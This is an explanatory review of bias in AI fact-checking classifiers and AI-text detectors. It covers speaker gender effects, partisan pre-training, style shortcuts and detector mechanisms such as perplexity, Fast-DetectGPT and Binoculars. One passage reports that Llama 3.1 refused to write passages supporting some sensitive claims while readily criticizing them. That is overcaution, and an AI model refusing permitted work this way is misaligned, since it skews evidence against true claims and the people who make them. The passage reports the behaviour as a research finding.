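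A veracity classifier could enter this loop if a platform used its verdicts as training labels to save on fact-checkers. Suppose each new classifier labels one group's claims false up to 2 percentage points more often than its training labels do. By Taori and Hashimoto's formula, the limit on the excess is 4 points if people label half of the new claims, but 40 points if they label only 5 percent. Judging truth is also more like the gender task than like spotting dogs, because a short claim often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it's true, which encourages guessing the more common label.

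AI-text detectors are less exposed, because their developers can generate the machine-written examples themselves and know the correct labels. But a developer who used a detector to keep machine text out of a training set would also discard the human writing it wrongly flags. If the detector wrongly flags mostly one group of writers, the next model will learn less from that group. Watermarks, hidden signals that a developer adds to a model's output, avoid this problem by marking the machine text directly. Google researchers adopted them for machine translations after worrying that their translation model was learning from its own output.

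## Does a model's verdict of true or false depend on who is speaking?

A model that judged only the claim would reach the same verdict whoever made it. Chalehchaleh and colleagues tested whether six models do this, using short political statements rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. They dropped statements that revealed the speaker's gender, which left 8,243 (4,805 true and 3,438 false). They gave each speaker three versions of a job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". The models were given only the statement and the title, and had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE".

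The share of statements whose verdict changed across the three titles ranged from 9.79 percent (Alibaba's Qwen-3 14B) to 35.13 percent (Meta's Llama-3.2 3B). Switching between the male and female titles changed 6.5 to 23.6 percent of verdicts. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini rejected the false statement "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled" when it was attributed to a "Male U.S. Representative" but accepted it when it was attributed to a "Female U.S. Representative".

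Most of these changes canceled out. With Llama-3.2 3B, replacing the male title with the female one turned about 12.9 percent of verdicts from false to true and 10.7 percent from true to false. The net effect was small for every model:

| Model | Extra "false" verdicts for men, per 1,000 statements |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 12B | 23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 23 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3 (not significant) |
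| Qwen-3 14B | -7 (more for women) |
| Phi-4 14B | -8 (more for women) |

The three largest effects all went against men. Chalehchaleh and colleagues measured their size with Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The highest value in the study was 0.17, for male versus neutral titles in Gemma, which is below the 0.2 conventionally considered small. The models also differed on neutral titles, which Llama-3.2 3B treated much like male ones and Llama-3.1 8B treated much like female ones.

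Some of the titles were odd, such as "Former Female President", since the US has never had one. A model that has memorized who made a famous statement may also respond to the mismatch between that person and the new title, which is different from trusting women more or less than men. The models also had no evidence, so they had to guess more than a real fact-checking service would. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models on 18 years of PolitiFact claims and concluded that they need carefully selected evidence even when they can reason at length and search the web. Such evidence would probably reduce the effect of a job title, but the gender study didn't test this.

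### How much of the flipping is noise?

If a model ignores the title but gives its usual verdict on each statement only 86 percent of the time, two answers about the same statement will differ with a probability of 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24 percent. That is as high as the highest male-female flip rate in the study, so random variation alone could in principle produce that rate.

Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran each model five times with different random seeds, so their data could show how often a verdict changes when the title stays the same. They reported averages across the runs but not this baseline, which would be simple to calculate. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, runs every input three times and reports the share of claims that get the same verdict each time. Three runs with one title would be the right comparison for the figures of 9.79 to 35.13 percent.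 Those figures are higher than the male-female flip rates partly because they compare three verdicts instead of two. When three yes-or-no verdicts disagree, exactly two of the three pairs differ, so the share of statements with any disagreement is always half the sum of the three pairwise flip rates.

The published numbers allow a partial check of whether the speaker's title affects the verdict. If it had no effect, verdicts would change about equally often between any two of the three titles. That is true of Llama-3.2 3B, whose verdicts changed 23.1 to 23.6 percent of the time, as they would if they were mostly random. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the neutral title was the odd one out for 7.42 percent of statements, the male title for 3.01 percent and the female title for 3.47 percent. Its verdicts therefore changed about 10 to 11 percent of the time between a neutral and a gendered title, but only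 6.5 percent of the time between a male and a female one. Noise can't easily explain that difference, so the wording of the title must have mattered. The main difference was between titles that mentioned gender and the one that didn't. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit gender terms trigger the model's safety training and make its answers more consistent.

Other studies have found plenty of noise:

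- *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeated multiple-choice questions to models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the size of the two Llama models, and found that they rarely came close to answering consistently.
- *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the same 50 pairs of answers ten times each. The verdicts had an average flip rate of 6.4 percent, even at a temperature of 0, the setting that should remove random word choice.
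- Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, reran DeepSeek-V3.2 at the same setting on 249 true articles that it had labeled fake, and 94 of them (37.8 percent) got a different label. Articles that a model gets wrong are more likely to be borderline cases, so the rate for all articles would be lower.

These studies used other models or tasks, so their rates can't be subtracted directly from those in the gender study, but they make it likely that much of the flipping is noise. The net differences between men and women are more trustworthy, because random variation would not systematically favor one gender, and the difference was statistically significant in five of the six models. But the gap was small, at most 23 verdicts per 1,000 statements.

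### Mostly men in the data

Another problem is that women made few of the labeled statements that models learn from. Of the 9,223 statements in the original collection that listed a job or affiliation, 507 had a male title and 114 a female one, while most titles were neutral. Chalehchaleh and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found more men than women in misinformation datasets. In one of those studies, classifiers trained on such data performed better on texts associated with men.

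A classifier can also learn a misleading pattern more easily from a small sample. Among the statements the researchers kept, 57.3 percent of those with an original female title were false, compared with 43.8 percent of those with a male one. The female figure covers only 110 statements, so it is weak evidence about women in politics. PolitiFact also chooses which claims to check, and a few frequently checked speakers could account for much of the difference. A classifier fine-tuned on this collection could still learn to treat a woman's title as a sign of falsehood. This might slightly improve its score on similar test data while making it wrongly flag more women who told the truth.

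The six models in the gender study were prompted without such fine-tuning. The three with the largest effects were biased in the opposite direction from the labels, so their results don't show that they amplified the imbalance in this dataset.

### Officials, experts and rumors

Gender is a poor reason to believe or doubt a claim, but other facts about a speaker can be good reasons. An epidemiologist is more likely than a random stranger to be right about a virus. It is unclear whether models can distinguish useful information about a source from a label that merely sounds authoritative.

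*In Generative AI We Trust* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and Bing Chat on 25 statements about five subjects, including COVID-19 and Russia's war against Ukraine. The researchers presented each statement without a source, then attributed it to US officials, Russian officials, and American and Russian social media users. On some tasks, the chatbots' performance varied with the named source. The researchers collected only one answer per prompt, so this study also lacks a measure of how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. With 25 statements per condition, a single changed verdict shifts accuracy by 4 percentage points.

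*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarizes more recent research suggesting that models respond to the wrong features of a source. When sources conflict, models prefer institutions to individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from a low-credibility source several times reverses that preference. Models also defer more to an earlier answer if it is labeled "human expert". In a large test, they distinguished reliable sources from unreliable ones little better than chance, and a source's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability. A propagandist could exploit all of these weaknesses by attributing a claim to an invented expert and repeating it on several sites.

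*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues bias people's judgments of fallacies more than they bias language models' judgments. So replacing a model with a human moderator might not reduce the influence of a speaker's identity.

### Training a classifier on one side's news

The speaker can also be a news outlet, and a classifier may judge outlets differently depending on the politics of its own training text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) established this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They started with RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, and made four versions by continuing its pre-training on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit forums. They then fine-tuned the original and all four versions on the same labeled examples of true and false political content. Only the partisan text differed, so it must have caused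 any consistent differences between the resulting classifiers.

The researchers first used the political compass test to check whether the extra text had changed the models' political leanings. The test turns responses to 62 statements into scores from -10 to 10 on a social and an economic scale. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to -3.03, on the liberal side. Most of the other shifts were fairly small, and longer training on more partisan text didn't push the models to either extreme.

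The classifiers' overall accuracy changed little. It was 88.8 percent for the original, 88.6 and 87.8 percent for the versions trained on left-leaning news and Reddit, and 86.5 and 86.0 percent for the right-leaning ones. But the left-leaning classifiers were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and less sensitive to misinformation from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, while the right-leaning classifiers showed the opposite pattern. For example, both left-leaning classifiers accepted a misleading passage that quoted Bernie Sanders on water prices in Flint, and both right-leaning ones rejected it. The results were reversed for a passage that quoted Donald Trump on crime.

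The results for individual outlets are less reliable than the general pattern. The classifier trained on left-leaning news scored 96.30 percent on National Review and 82.35 percent on the Washington Times, which match 26 out of 27 and 14 out of 17. Several outlets seem to have contributed only a few dozen items or fewer, so one different verdict could change a score by 4 to 6 points. The scores also don't show how often a classifier wrongly rejects true stories. If most of an outlet's items were false, a classifier could score well on it by rejecting everything.

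Later studies moved from small fine-tuned classifiers to chatbots, and many tested political labels instead of truth. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 label articles as left, center or right. One of their datasets has 1,022 sets of three articles, and each set covers a single event with one article from the left, one from the center and one from the right. GPT-3.5 called 60.5 percent of the left-leaning articles in this dataset centrist, a larger share than for the right-leaning ones. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model leans left, since a left-leaning model would treat left-leaning text as neutral. But the pattern varied by topic and reversed on some. The left-leaning articles were also longer and tended to show their slant later in the text, which could have made it harder to detect.

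Newer chatbots still have trouble labeling political bias. In a study by Banik and colleagues, three people labeled news posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict by which side, if any, each post was biased against. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.65 to 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while GPT-5's agreement with their final labels was only 0.338 without guidelines. One reason may be that the models often confused a quoted person's opinion with the author's. A fact-checking model with the same weakness might penalize a reporter who quotes a false claim to refute it.

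Safety training could introduce another political imbalance. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to write passages for and against claims, which a fact-checking system could then use as evidence. The model refused to support some claims, including some about Trump and COVID-19, but readily criticized the same claims. A system that relied on those passages would have evidence only against these claims. This is harmless if a claim is false, but it puts true claims on sensitive subjects at a disadvantage.

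### When style stands in for falsehood

The "speaker" may also be a machine. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, which found classifiers much better at catching machine-written fakes than human-written ones, has a more troubling result about true stories. The researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase real news and gave the paraphrases to the same classifiers. These are the results for the large version of RoBERTa on celebrity news:

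| Type of article | Labeled correctly |
| --- | --- |
| True, written by people | 80.9% |
| False, written by people | 78.0% |
| False, written by ChatGPT | 99.9% |
| True, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 24.2% |

The false positive rate was about 19 percent for human-written news and 76 percent for ChatGPT's paraphrases. Loss of meaning probably doesn't explain the gap, because in a sample of 100 pairs from each dataset, the paraphrases stayed close in meaning to the originals and two raters found them about as authentic as the originals.

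The cause was most likely a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. The training set included both true and fake human-written articles, but every machine-written article in it was fake, so a classifier could label all the machine-written articles correctly by recognizing ChatGPT's style, without learning anything about truth. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on measurable features of the text, such as punctuation and word length. It caught 95.8 percent of machine-written fakes and 47.3 percent of human-written ones. When they removed the features that distinguished the two kinds of fakes, the figures moved closer together, to 86.5 and 53.9 percent. When they added true paraphrases to RoBERTa's training set, its accuracy on such articles rose from 24.2 to 90.7 percent.

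This bias is severe, but it is not amplification, because the training labels already marked every machine-written article as fake. The classifier labeled about three quarters of the true machine-written articles as fake.

Other research, cited in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), has found the opposite: machine-written misinformation is often harder to detect than the human kind. The two findings can both be right, because a classifier trained on ChatGPT's fakes can recognize their style, while a reader or model without that training has only a fluent, plausible article to judge.

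*Truth over Tricks* (2025) examined a broader set of shortcuts, including sentiment, style, topic and perplexity. According to Lai's summary, detectors got much worse when the researchers planted misleading cues of these kinds. A veracity classifier that relies on perplexity could penalize predictable writing whether or not it is true.

Lai's study tested whether newer chatbots are more likely to label true articles fake in one genre than in another. All of the articles were true and came from the same collection of celebrity news, but 1,421 were entertainment gossip and 379 were hard news, such as politics or crime. GPT-5.2 labeled 20.9 percent of the gossip and 12.1 percent of the hard news fake, while DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 17.5 and 7.4 percent fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had very low false positive rates and no significant gap between the genres. That alone doesn't prove that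 they are better at telling true articles from fake ones, because a model that labels almost everything real would get the same result.

Style explained little of the gap. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the gossip articles as sober news reports. DeepSeek's own false positive rate stayed at 10 percent, and GPT-5.2's rose from 22 to 32 percent. With only 50 articles, the test could have missed a modest effect. The models' explanations for 85 errors suggest other reasons. In about 41 percent of them, the model treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, and in about 32 percent it dismissed entertainment journalism as a weak source (some did both). These chatbots seem to have moved from penalizing a style to penalizing a kind of publication. That may be a reasonable guess on average, but it is unfair to a gossip reporter with an accurate story.

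### Languages and dialects

A model's verdict on a claim can also depend on the speaker's language. Kuznetsova and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Bing Chat the same statements in English, Russian and Ukrainian. On average, ChatGPT was right 72 percent of the time and Bing Chat 67 percent, but both showed significant disparities between languages with plenty of training text and those with less. The chatbots date from 2023, so the size of the disparities is out of date.

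Languages also differ in how speakers signal where they got their information. Turkish verbs can take a suffix that shows whether the speaker witnessed an event or learned of it indirectly. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a 2026 experiment with these suffixes in which a source's credibility had a stable effect on people. Its effect on language models was unstable and often went the wrong way, which an English-only test would not have shown.

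In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on ten datasets in five languages. Fine-tuning consistently worked better, and small fine-tuned models often beat larger models that were only prompted. The main obstacle to fine-tuning is a shortage of labeled examples. The fake news datasets had 18,556 training items in English, 5,760 in Portuguese and 676 in Spanish. Speakers of a language with few labeled examples may therefore get the weaker, prompted kind of classifier.

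The same shortage makes it hard to measure how much worse classifiers treat them. In the Bulgarian dataset of harmful tweets about COVID-19, only about ten of the 325 test items (3 percent) are harmful, so one more miss would lower a classifier's true positive rate by about 10 percentage points.

Dialect can matter within a single language. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were more likely than others to be labeled offensive. Feng and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that annotators' errors can make models trained on their labels more unfair. The finding concerns offensiveness, so it doesn't prove that classifiers that judge truth have the same bias. But they also learn from human labels, and an annotator who misreads a dialect could misjudge a claim written in it.

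### What a wrong verdict does to readers

People already ask chatbots for verdicts on a large scale. *Fact-check?* (2026) collected Grok's answers about 24,439 posts that users of the social network X had asked it to check. Grok called 40.0 percent true, 37.9 percent false and 20.0 percent mixed, and gave no verdict on the rest. If those verdicts are roughly right, many of the posts that people ask chatbots to check are true, so how often a chatbot calls true posts false matters about as much as how well it catches false ones.

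*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized experiment on how such verdicts affect readers of political headlines. ChatGPT correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, yet its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. The one benefit was that people became more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled correctly, but it labeled only 15 percent of the true headlines as true.

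Newer chatbots make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes still persuade people. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans rate their trust in headlines from 1 to 5, discuss them with a fact-checking chatbot based on GPT-5.1, and rate them again. The average changes in the two experiments were:

| Headline and verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
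| --- | --- | --- |
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | -0.96 | -1.02 |
| False headline, called false | -0.78 | -0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline hurt about as much as a correct one helped. People were harder to mislead about false headlines. The researchers couldn't assign wrong verdicts at random, so the headlines the chatbot got wrong may have been unusually confusing, but the effect was in the same direction as in the earlier experiment.

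The chatbot had two versions, one with instructions and news sources from the left and one with those from the right. Participants mostly followed both, whatever their own politics. The left-leaning version correctly labeled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines, and the right-leaning one 80 to 86 percent. When participants could choose, 88.8 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64.2 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Conservatives were therefore more likely than liberals to choose the version that mislabeled more true headlines.

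Together with the earlier results, these give a rough idea of which biases matter most. The largest gap in error rates between male and female speakers in the gender study was 2.81 percentage points. If that was a gap in false positive rates, about 28 more of every 1,000 true statements by men would be labeled "false". Each would lose a point of trust instead of gaining one, a difference of about 2 points, so the average loss would be less than 0.06 points per true statement. The average loss would be about 0.2 points for DeepSeek's 10-percentage-point gap between gossip and hard news, and more than 1 point on a 5-point scale for RoBERTa's 57-percentage-point gap between human-written news and ChatGPT's paraphrases. That classifier is old, but many honest writers now polish their work with a chatbot, so even a much smaller gap of this kind could do more harm than the gender gap.

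## How do AI-text detectors work, and why do they mistake some human writing for machine text?

An AI-text detector has only the finished text to work with. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, contrasts this with the Turing test, where a questioner who suspects a machine is answering can ask another question. A detector can't do this, so it has to rely on traces that the writing process left in the text.

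The best-known trace of machine text is predictability. Language models learn from the combined habits of many writers, and they favor words that are common in a given context. A person choosing words to express a particular thought follows those habits less closely. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to detect machine text, as do many other detectors.

### How to calculate perplexity

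Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given language model. The model goes through the text from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of L words with probabilities p₁ to p_L:

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L]

This is the same as multiplying all the probabilities, taking the L-th root and dividing 1 by the result. Here are two sentences with made-up probabilities:

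| | She opened the door | She opened the accordion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "She" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "opened" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "the" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Last word | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| All four multiplied | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Perplexity | 5.6 | 31.6 |

A perplexity of 5.6 means that the words were as hard to predict, on average, as a random pick from 5.6 equally likely options. One unexpected word raises this to 31.6, though a single such word would barely change the perplexity of a long essay.

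Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, used GPT-2 to measure how surprising each word was in 200 essays by people and 200 by GPT-4-Turbo on similar topics. The machine essays clustered at lower average surprise, and their surprise varied less from word to word.

### Scores that measure predictability alone

The simplest detectors flag a text if it is more predictable than some threshold. Some measure predictability with perplexity. Others use log-rank, which is based on where each word falls in the model's ranked list of candidates, so a text looks machine-written if most of its words are near the top.

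These scores reflect how predictable the subject is as well as how predictable the writer is. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text because the scoring model was not given the prompt that made such an odd combination of words likely. Conversely, a person's write-up of a standard lab procedure can have low perplexity and be mistaken for machine text, because almost any careful account of the procedure would be predictable.

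### Scores that compare each word with its alternatives

Bao and colleagues' detector, Fast-DetectGPT, corrects for this by comparing the actual words with others that would have fit in the same places:

d = (log p(text) − μ) / σ

Here log p(text) is the sum of the log probabilities of the actual words. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that this sum would have if someone drew every word at random from the model's probabilities.

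Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three candidates for the next word. The expected log probability is −0.802. The top candidate has a log probability of −0.357, so choosing it adds 0.445 to the numerator. A passage with 25 such choices scores about 3.2 if the writer always picks the top candidate, and about zero on average if the writer picks candidates in proportion to their probabilities.

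Suppose that after "on behalf" the model gives "of" a probability of 0.99 and one other word 0.01. A detector based on perplexity counts "of" as strong evidence of machine writing because it is so predictable. But a random draw from the model would nearly always produce "of" too, so in Fast-DetectGPT the word adds only 0.046 to the numerator, about a tenth as much as in the first example. Formal prose contains many such fixed phrases, and Fast-DetectGPT hardly counts them as evidence of machine writing.

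In Bao and colleagues' tests, machine-written texts typically scored around 3 and human-written texts close to 0. The detector caught 80 percent of ChatGPT's texts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human ones.

Hans and colleagues' detector, Binoculars, makes a similar correction with two closely related models:

score = log perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity

Cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's next-word predictions are to the other model. It is high for strange subjects because any writer would be hard to predict on them. Binoculars flags texts that score below about 0.9, and it correctly flagged the capybara text at 0.73. It caught over 90 percent of machine-written samples at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. It also correctly classified 99.67 percent of essays by learners of English, both before and after grammar correction. But adjusting for cross-perplexity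 doesn't help with texts that models have nearly memorized. Binoculars classified three of 11 famous texts as machine-written, including the US Constitution.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

A fine-tuned classifier is a pre-trained model trained further on labeled examples of human and machine text. The model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and a final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Fine-tuning adjusts the model and these weights until the scores separate the two kinds of text. Besides predictability, the classifier can use any other pattern in the examples, including quirks found in only one generator (a model that writes text).

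Commercial detectors use different approaches. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity among other signals, while Pangram is a trained classifier that doesn't use it.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on documents that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service. For false positives, they used documents from 2018 to 2022, which are almost certainly human-written. These are the shares that six of the detectors wrongly flagged:

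| Detector | Type | Original | After editing by a native speaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood | Predictability alone | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Compared with alternatives | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Compared with alternatives | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Fine-tuned | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Fine-tuned | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The researchers converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. When a detector flags nearly every document, the most likely reason is that 0.5 is a bad threshold for it. The detector might still score machine text higher than human text, but the study had no machine text to test this on. The table is better evidence that detectors of the same type can behave very differently, and that applying one threshold to all of them will produce very different verdicts on the same human-written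 manuscript.

### What an ideal detector would calculate

Suppose a researcher knew exactly how likely every possible text was to come from a machine and from a person. The best score would then be the likelihood ratio:

Λ(text) = P(text | machine) / P(text | human)

A ratio above 1 is evidence for a machine, and a ratio below 1 is evidence for a person. Here are three sentences with invented probabilities, in chances per million:

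| Sentence | From a machine | From a person | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal, written by a person | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Casual, written by a person | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Written by a chatbot | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The ratio correctly ranks the chatbot's sentence highest. A score based on predictability alone uses only a rough version of the first column and leaves out the second, which shows that people often write the formal sentence too. It therefore ranks the formal sentence (8) above the chatbot's (4), so any threshold low enough to catch the chatbot will also flag the person who wrote formally.

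Smirnov (2026) makes this argument in *Amplifying, Not Learning* and tests it by measuring how often a random formal text by a person looked more machine-like than a random informal one, where 0.5 means no preference. Predictability alone gave 0.78, which fell to 0.51 as Smirnov gradually restored an estimate of the human term. Existing detectors fit the same pattern, with 0.907 for log-rank and 0.675 for a perplexity score, compared with 0.454 for Binoculars and 0.328 for Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT leaned the other way, rating the informal human text as more machine-like about two thirds of the time.

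Even the ideal score makes mistakes if people and machines sometimes write the same things. Schnell gives the smallest possible error rate when half of all texts are machine-written:

error = overlap / 2

The overlap is the sum, over all possible texts, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If it is 10 percent, the best detector is wrong about 5 percent of texts. Longer texts can reduce the overlap. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) reviews a proof that detection becomes reliable with enough text as long as human and machine writing differ at all, although a single student essay may be too short.

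A deeper problem, as Schnell points out, is that "human writing" has no single distribution. A sentence that is common among lawyers may be very rare on internet forums. A developer who uses forum posts to estimate how likely a person is to write a given sentence will underestimate how often people write like lawyers, which again makes formal writing look machine-written.

### Smirnov's explanation for fine-tuned detectors

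A fine-tuned classifier doesn't calculate perplexity, but it makes the same mistake. Smirnov's explanation is that pre-training has already sorted texts by how predictable they are. The model represents each text as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. One direction in that space runs from surprising texts to predictable ones, and a text's position along it is its typicality. Smirnov argues that fine-tuning mostly stretches this direction and sets a threshold on it, and adds little else that works on unfamiliar generators.

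Most of the experiments used ELECTRA, a small model from 2020, fine-tuned on human and ChatGPT answers to questions. To find out how much the model could do before fine-tuning, Smirnov left it untouched and trained only a linear probe, a simple formula that weights its numbers and adds them up. On text from unfamiliar generators, the probe had an AUC (the chance that a random machine text outscores a random human one) of 0.752, and the fully fine-tuned detector had one of 0.831. Since 0.5 is chance, the probe recovered this share of the detector's above-chance performance:

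(0.752 − 0.5) / (0.831 − 0.5) = 76 percent

Most of the useful information was therefore present before fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that the information was typicality. To test this, Smirnov compared human and machine texts that had the same typicality. The detector's AUC on unfamiliar generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58, close to chance. When Smirnov instead matched the texts on perplexity as measured by a separate language model, the AUC fell only to 0.83. Typicality is therefore not the same as perplexity, and perplexity measured by a separate model is a poor substitute for it.

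Matching typicality made no difference on New York Times articles, where the AUC stayed at 0.99. The training data had included similar text, and the detector had evidently learned other differences between human and machine writing from it, but these helped little with text from new generators.

Smirnov also changed texts to test how the detector's scores would respond. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, let 86 of 100 machine texts that the detector had caught pass as human. Minimal grammar corrections to essays by non-native speakers raised their machine scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the increase for native writing that was already fluent. Similar edits to clean New York Times articles had almost no effect, so the gain in fluency, not the editing itself, caused the increase.

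Park and colleagues' results support this only in part, since polishing a text made it look more machine-like to some detectors but not to all of them. After native speakers edited the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged more of them, but MAGE and RADAR flagged fewer, and heavier editing produced larger shifts in both directions. Professional editors also replace words and restructure sentences, so their changes go beyond minimal grammar correction. When Park and colleagues looked separately at grammar edits, RoBERTa's score fell by only 0.004, but that detector already flagged 93 percent of the originals, which left its scores little room to rise.

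### Does fine-tuning amplify the bias?

Smirnov uses "amplifying" to mean stretching the typicality direction. Stretching doesn't change the order of texts along that direction, so it doesn't by itself make the detector more biased against formal writers than the pre-trained model was. In one of Smirnov's comparisons, the fine-tuned detector was better at telling machine text from formal essays, with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.74 for a probe on the untouched model. The probe was trained on far fewer examples, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that the detector inherited a bias from pre-training and that fine-tuning reduced it for familiar generators.

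The threshold can still enlarge the gap in verdicts.

### Why fluent, formal writing is at risk

Smirnov found that 74 to 98 percent of texts by commercial models from 2025 were more predictable (had lower perplexity) than the median professional human text of the same length. A detector that judges text by how typical it is will therefore rate the most polished human writing as closest to machine text. The ELECTRA detector gave the median formal essay by a native speaker a machine score of 99.5 percent, but gave machine text generated at a high temperature only 10.5 percent.

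The number of people this harms depends heavily on the detector's threshold. At its default threshold, the detector flagged 70 percent of the formal essays. At a threshold set for a 1 percent false alarm rate on a reference set of more informal human text, it flagged 40 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1 percent rate, but it wouldn't apply to students who write formally. At a stricter threshold that still caught 90 percent of a familiar kind of machine text, the detector flagged only 5.5 percent of the essays.

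The strict threshold is less useful against new models. When set to catch 90 percent of the text from unfamiliar generators, the detector also flagged 69 percent of formal human writing from other collections. The figure was 13 percent when the human and machine texts came from the same domain.

Smirnov also compared different kinds of human writing at the threshold where the detector catches 90 percent of familiar machine text. This comparison used a different training run, so its rate for formal essays differs slightly from the 5.5 percent above.

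| Human writing | Wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Formal essays by native speakers | 8.0% |
| Academic papers | 7.1% |
| New York Times articles | 0.8% |
| Reddit posts | 0.5% |
| Essays by learners of English | about 0.1% |
| African American English | about 0.1% |
| Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English) | about 0.1% |

On this evidence, the detector is biased against predictable formal prose rather than nonstandard English. However, the low rates at the bottom of the table depend on the threshold. At the default threshold, the same kind of detector flagged 46.5 percent of the Hinglish texts. A teacher who uses a public detector at its default settings could therefore accuse many of the writers who are rarely flagged in the table.

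Detectors also differ in how often they flag formal writing. Smirnov set eight of them to flag 5 percent of informal human texts. The four best at detecting machine text flagged 71 to 98 percent of the formal essays, and the other four flagged 2 to 12 percent.

### Simple vocabulary or polished prose?

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) gives the older explanation for false positives, which is that people writing in a second language use a limited vocabulary, and this lowers the perplexity of their text.

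Smirnov agrees that detectors flag predictable writing as machine text but disagrees about whose writing is predictable. In Smirnov's view, a learner's mistakes make a text less predictable and so less likely to be flagged, and correcting them makes a flag more likely.

Both effects could exist at once, since simple words make a text more predictable and mistakes make it less so. A learner who writes plain, correct English might then be more likely to be mistaken for a machine than one who makes many errors. The older explanation also doesn't hold everywhere. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found that Czech by non-native speakers had no lower perplexity than Czech by native speakers, and that current detectors worked without relying on perplexity.

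The two explanations lead to different advice. A writer can fix a small vocabulary by using less common words, but if typicality is the problem, a fluent writer has to write less conventionally. Smirnov estimates that some formal essays would have to become more unusual than 76 percent of human texts to avoid being flagged. A writer couldn't use a perplexity calculator to check whether a text had become unusual enough, because the detector's scores closely followed its internal measure of typicality, while their link with GPT-2's perplexity was no longer significant once the texts were the same length.

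### Newer and closed detectors

Smirnov's evidence for the mechanism comes from models whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, which commercial detectors generally don't allow. The claim that pre-training supplies most of the signal applies to older generators, because on text from commercial models of 2025, the typicality direction in the untouched models couldn't separate machine text from New York Times articles at all. The bias also appeared outside English prose. A detector trained on Chinese flagged 14.5 percent of formal Wikipedia text, compared with 1.8 percent of informal writing.

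Smirnov calls the unfairness a structural property of this way of detecting machine text and predicts that it won't fade as generators improve. Results from late 2026 are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of that claim. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English texts by people, drawn from collections that include student essays and academic writing. The detector caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the human ones, so its false positive rate for such a mix is probably below about 0.03 percent, though it could be higher for a small group of writers within the mix. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector.

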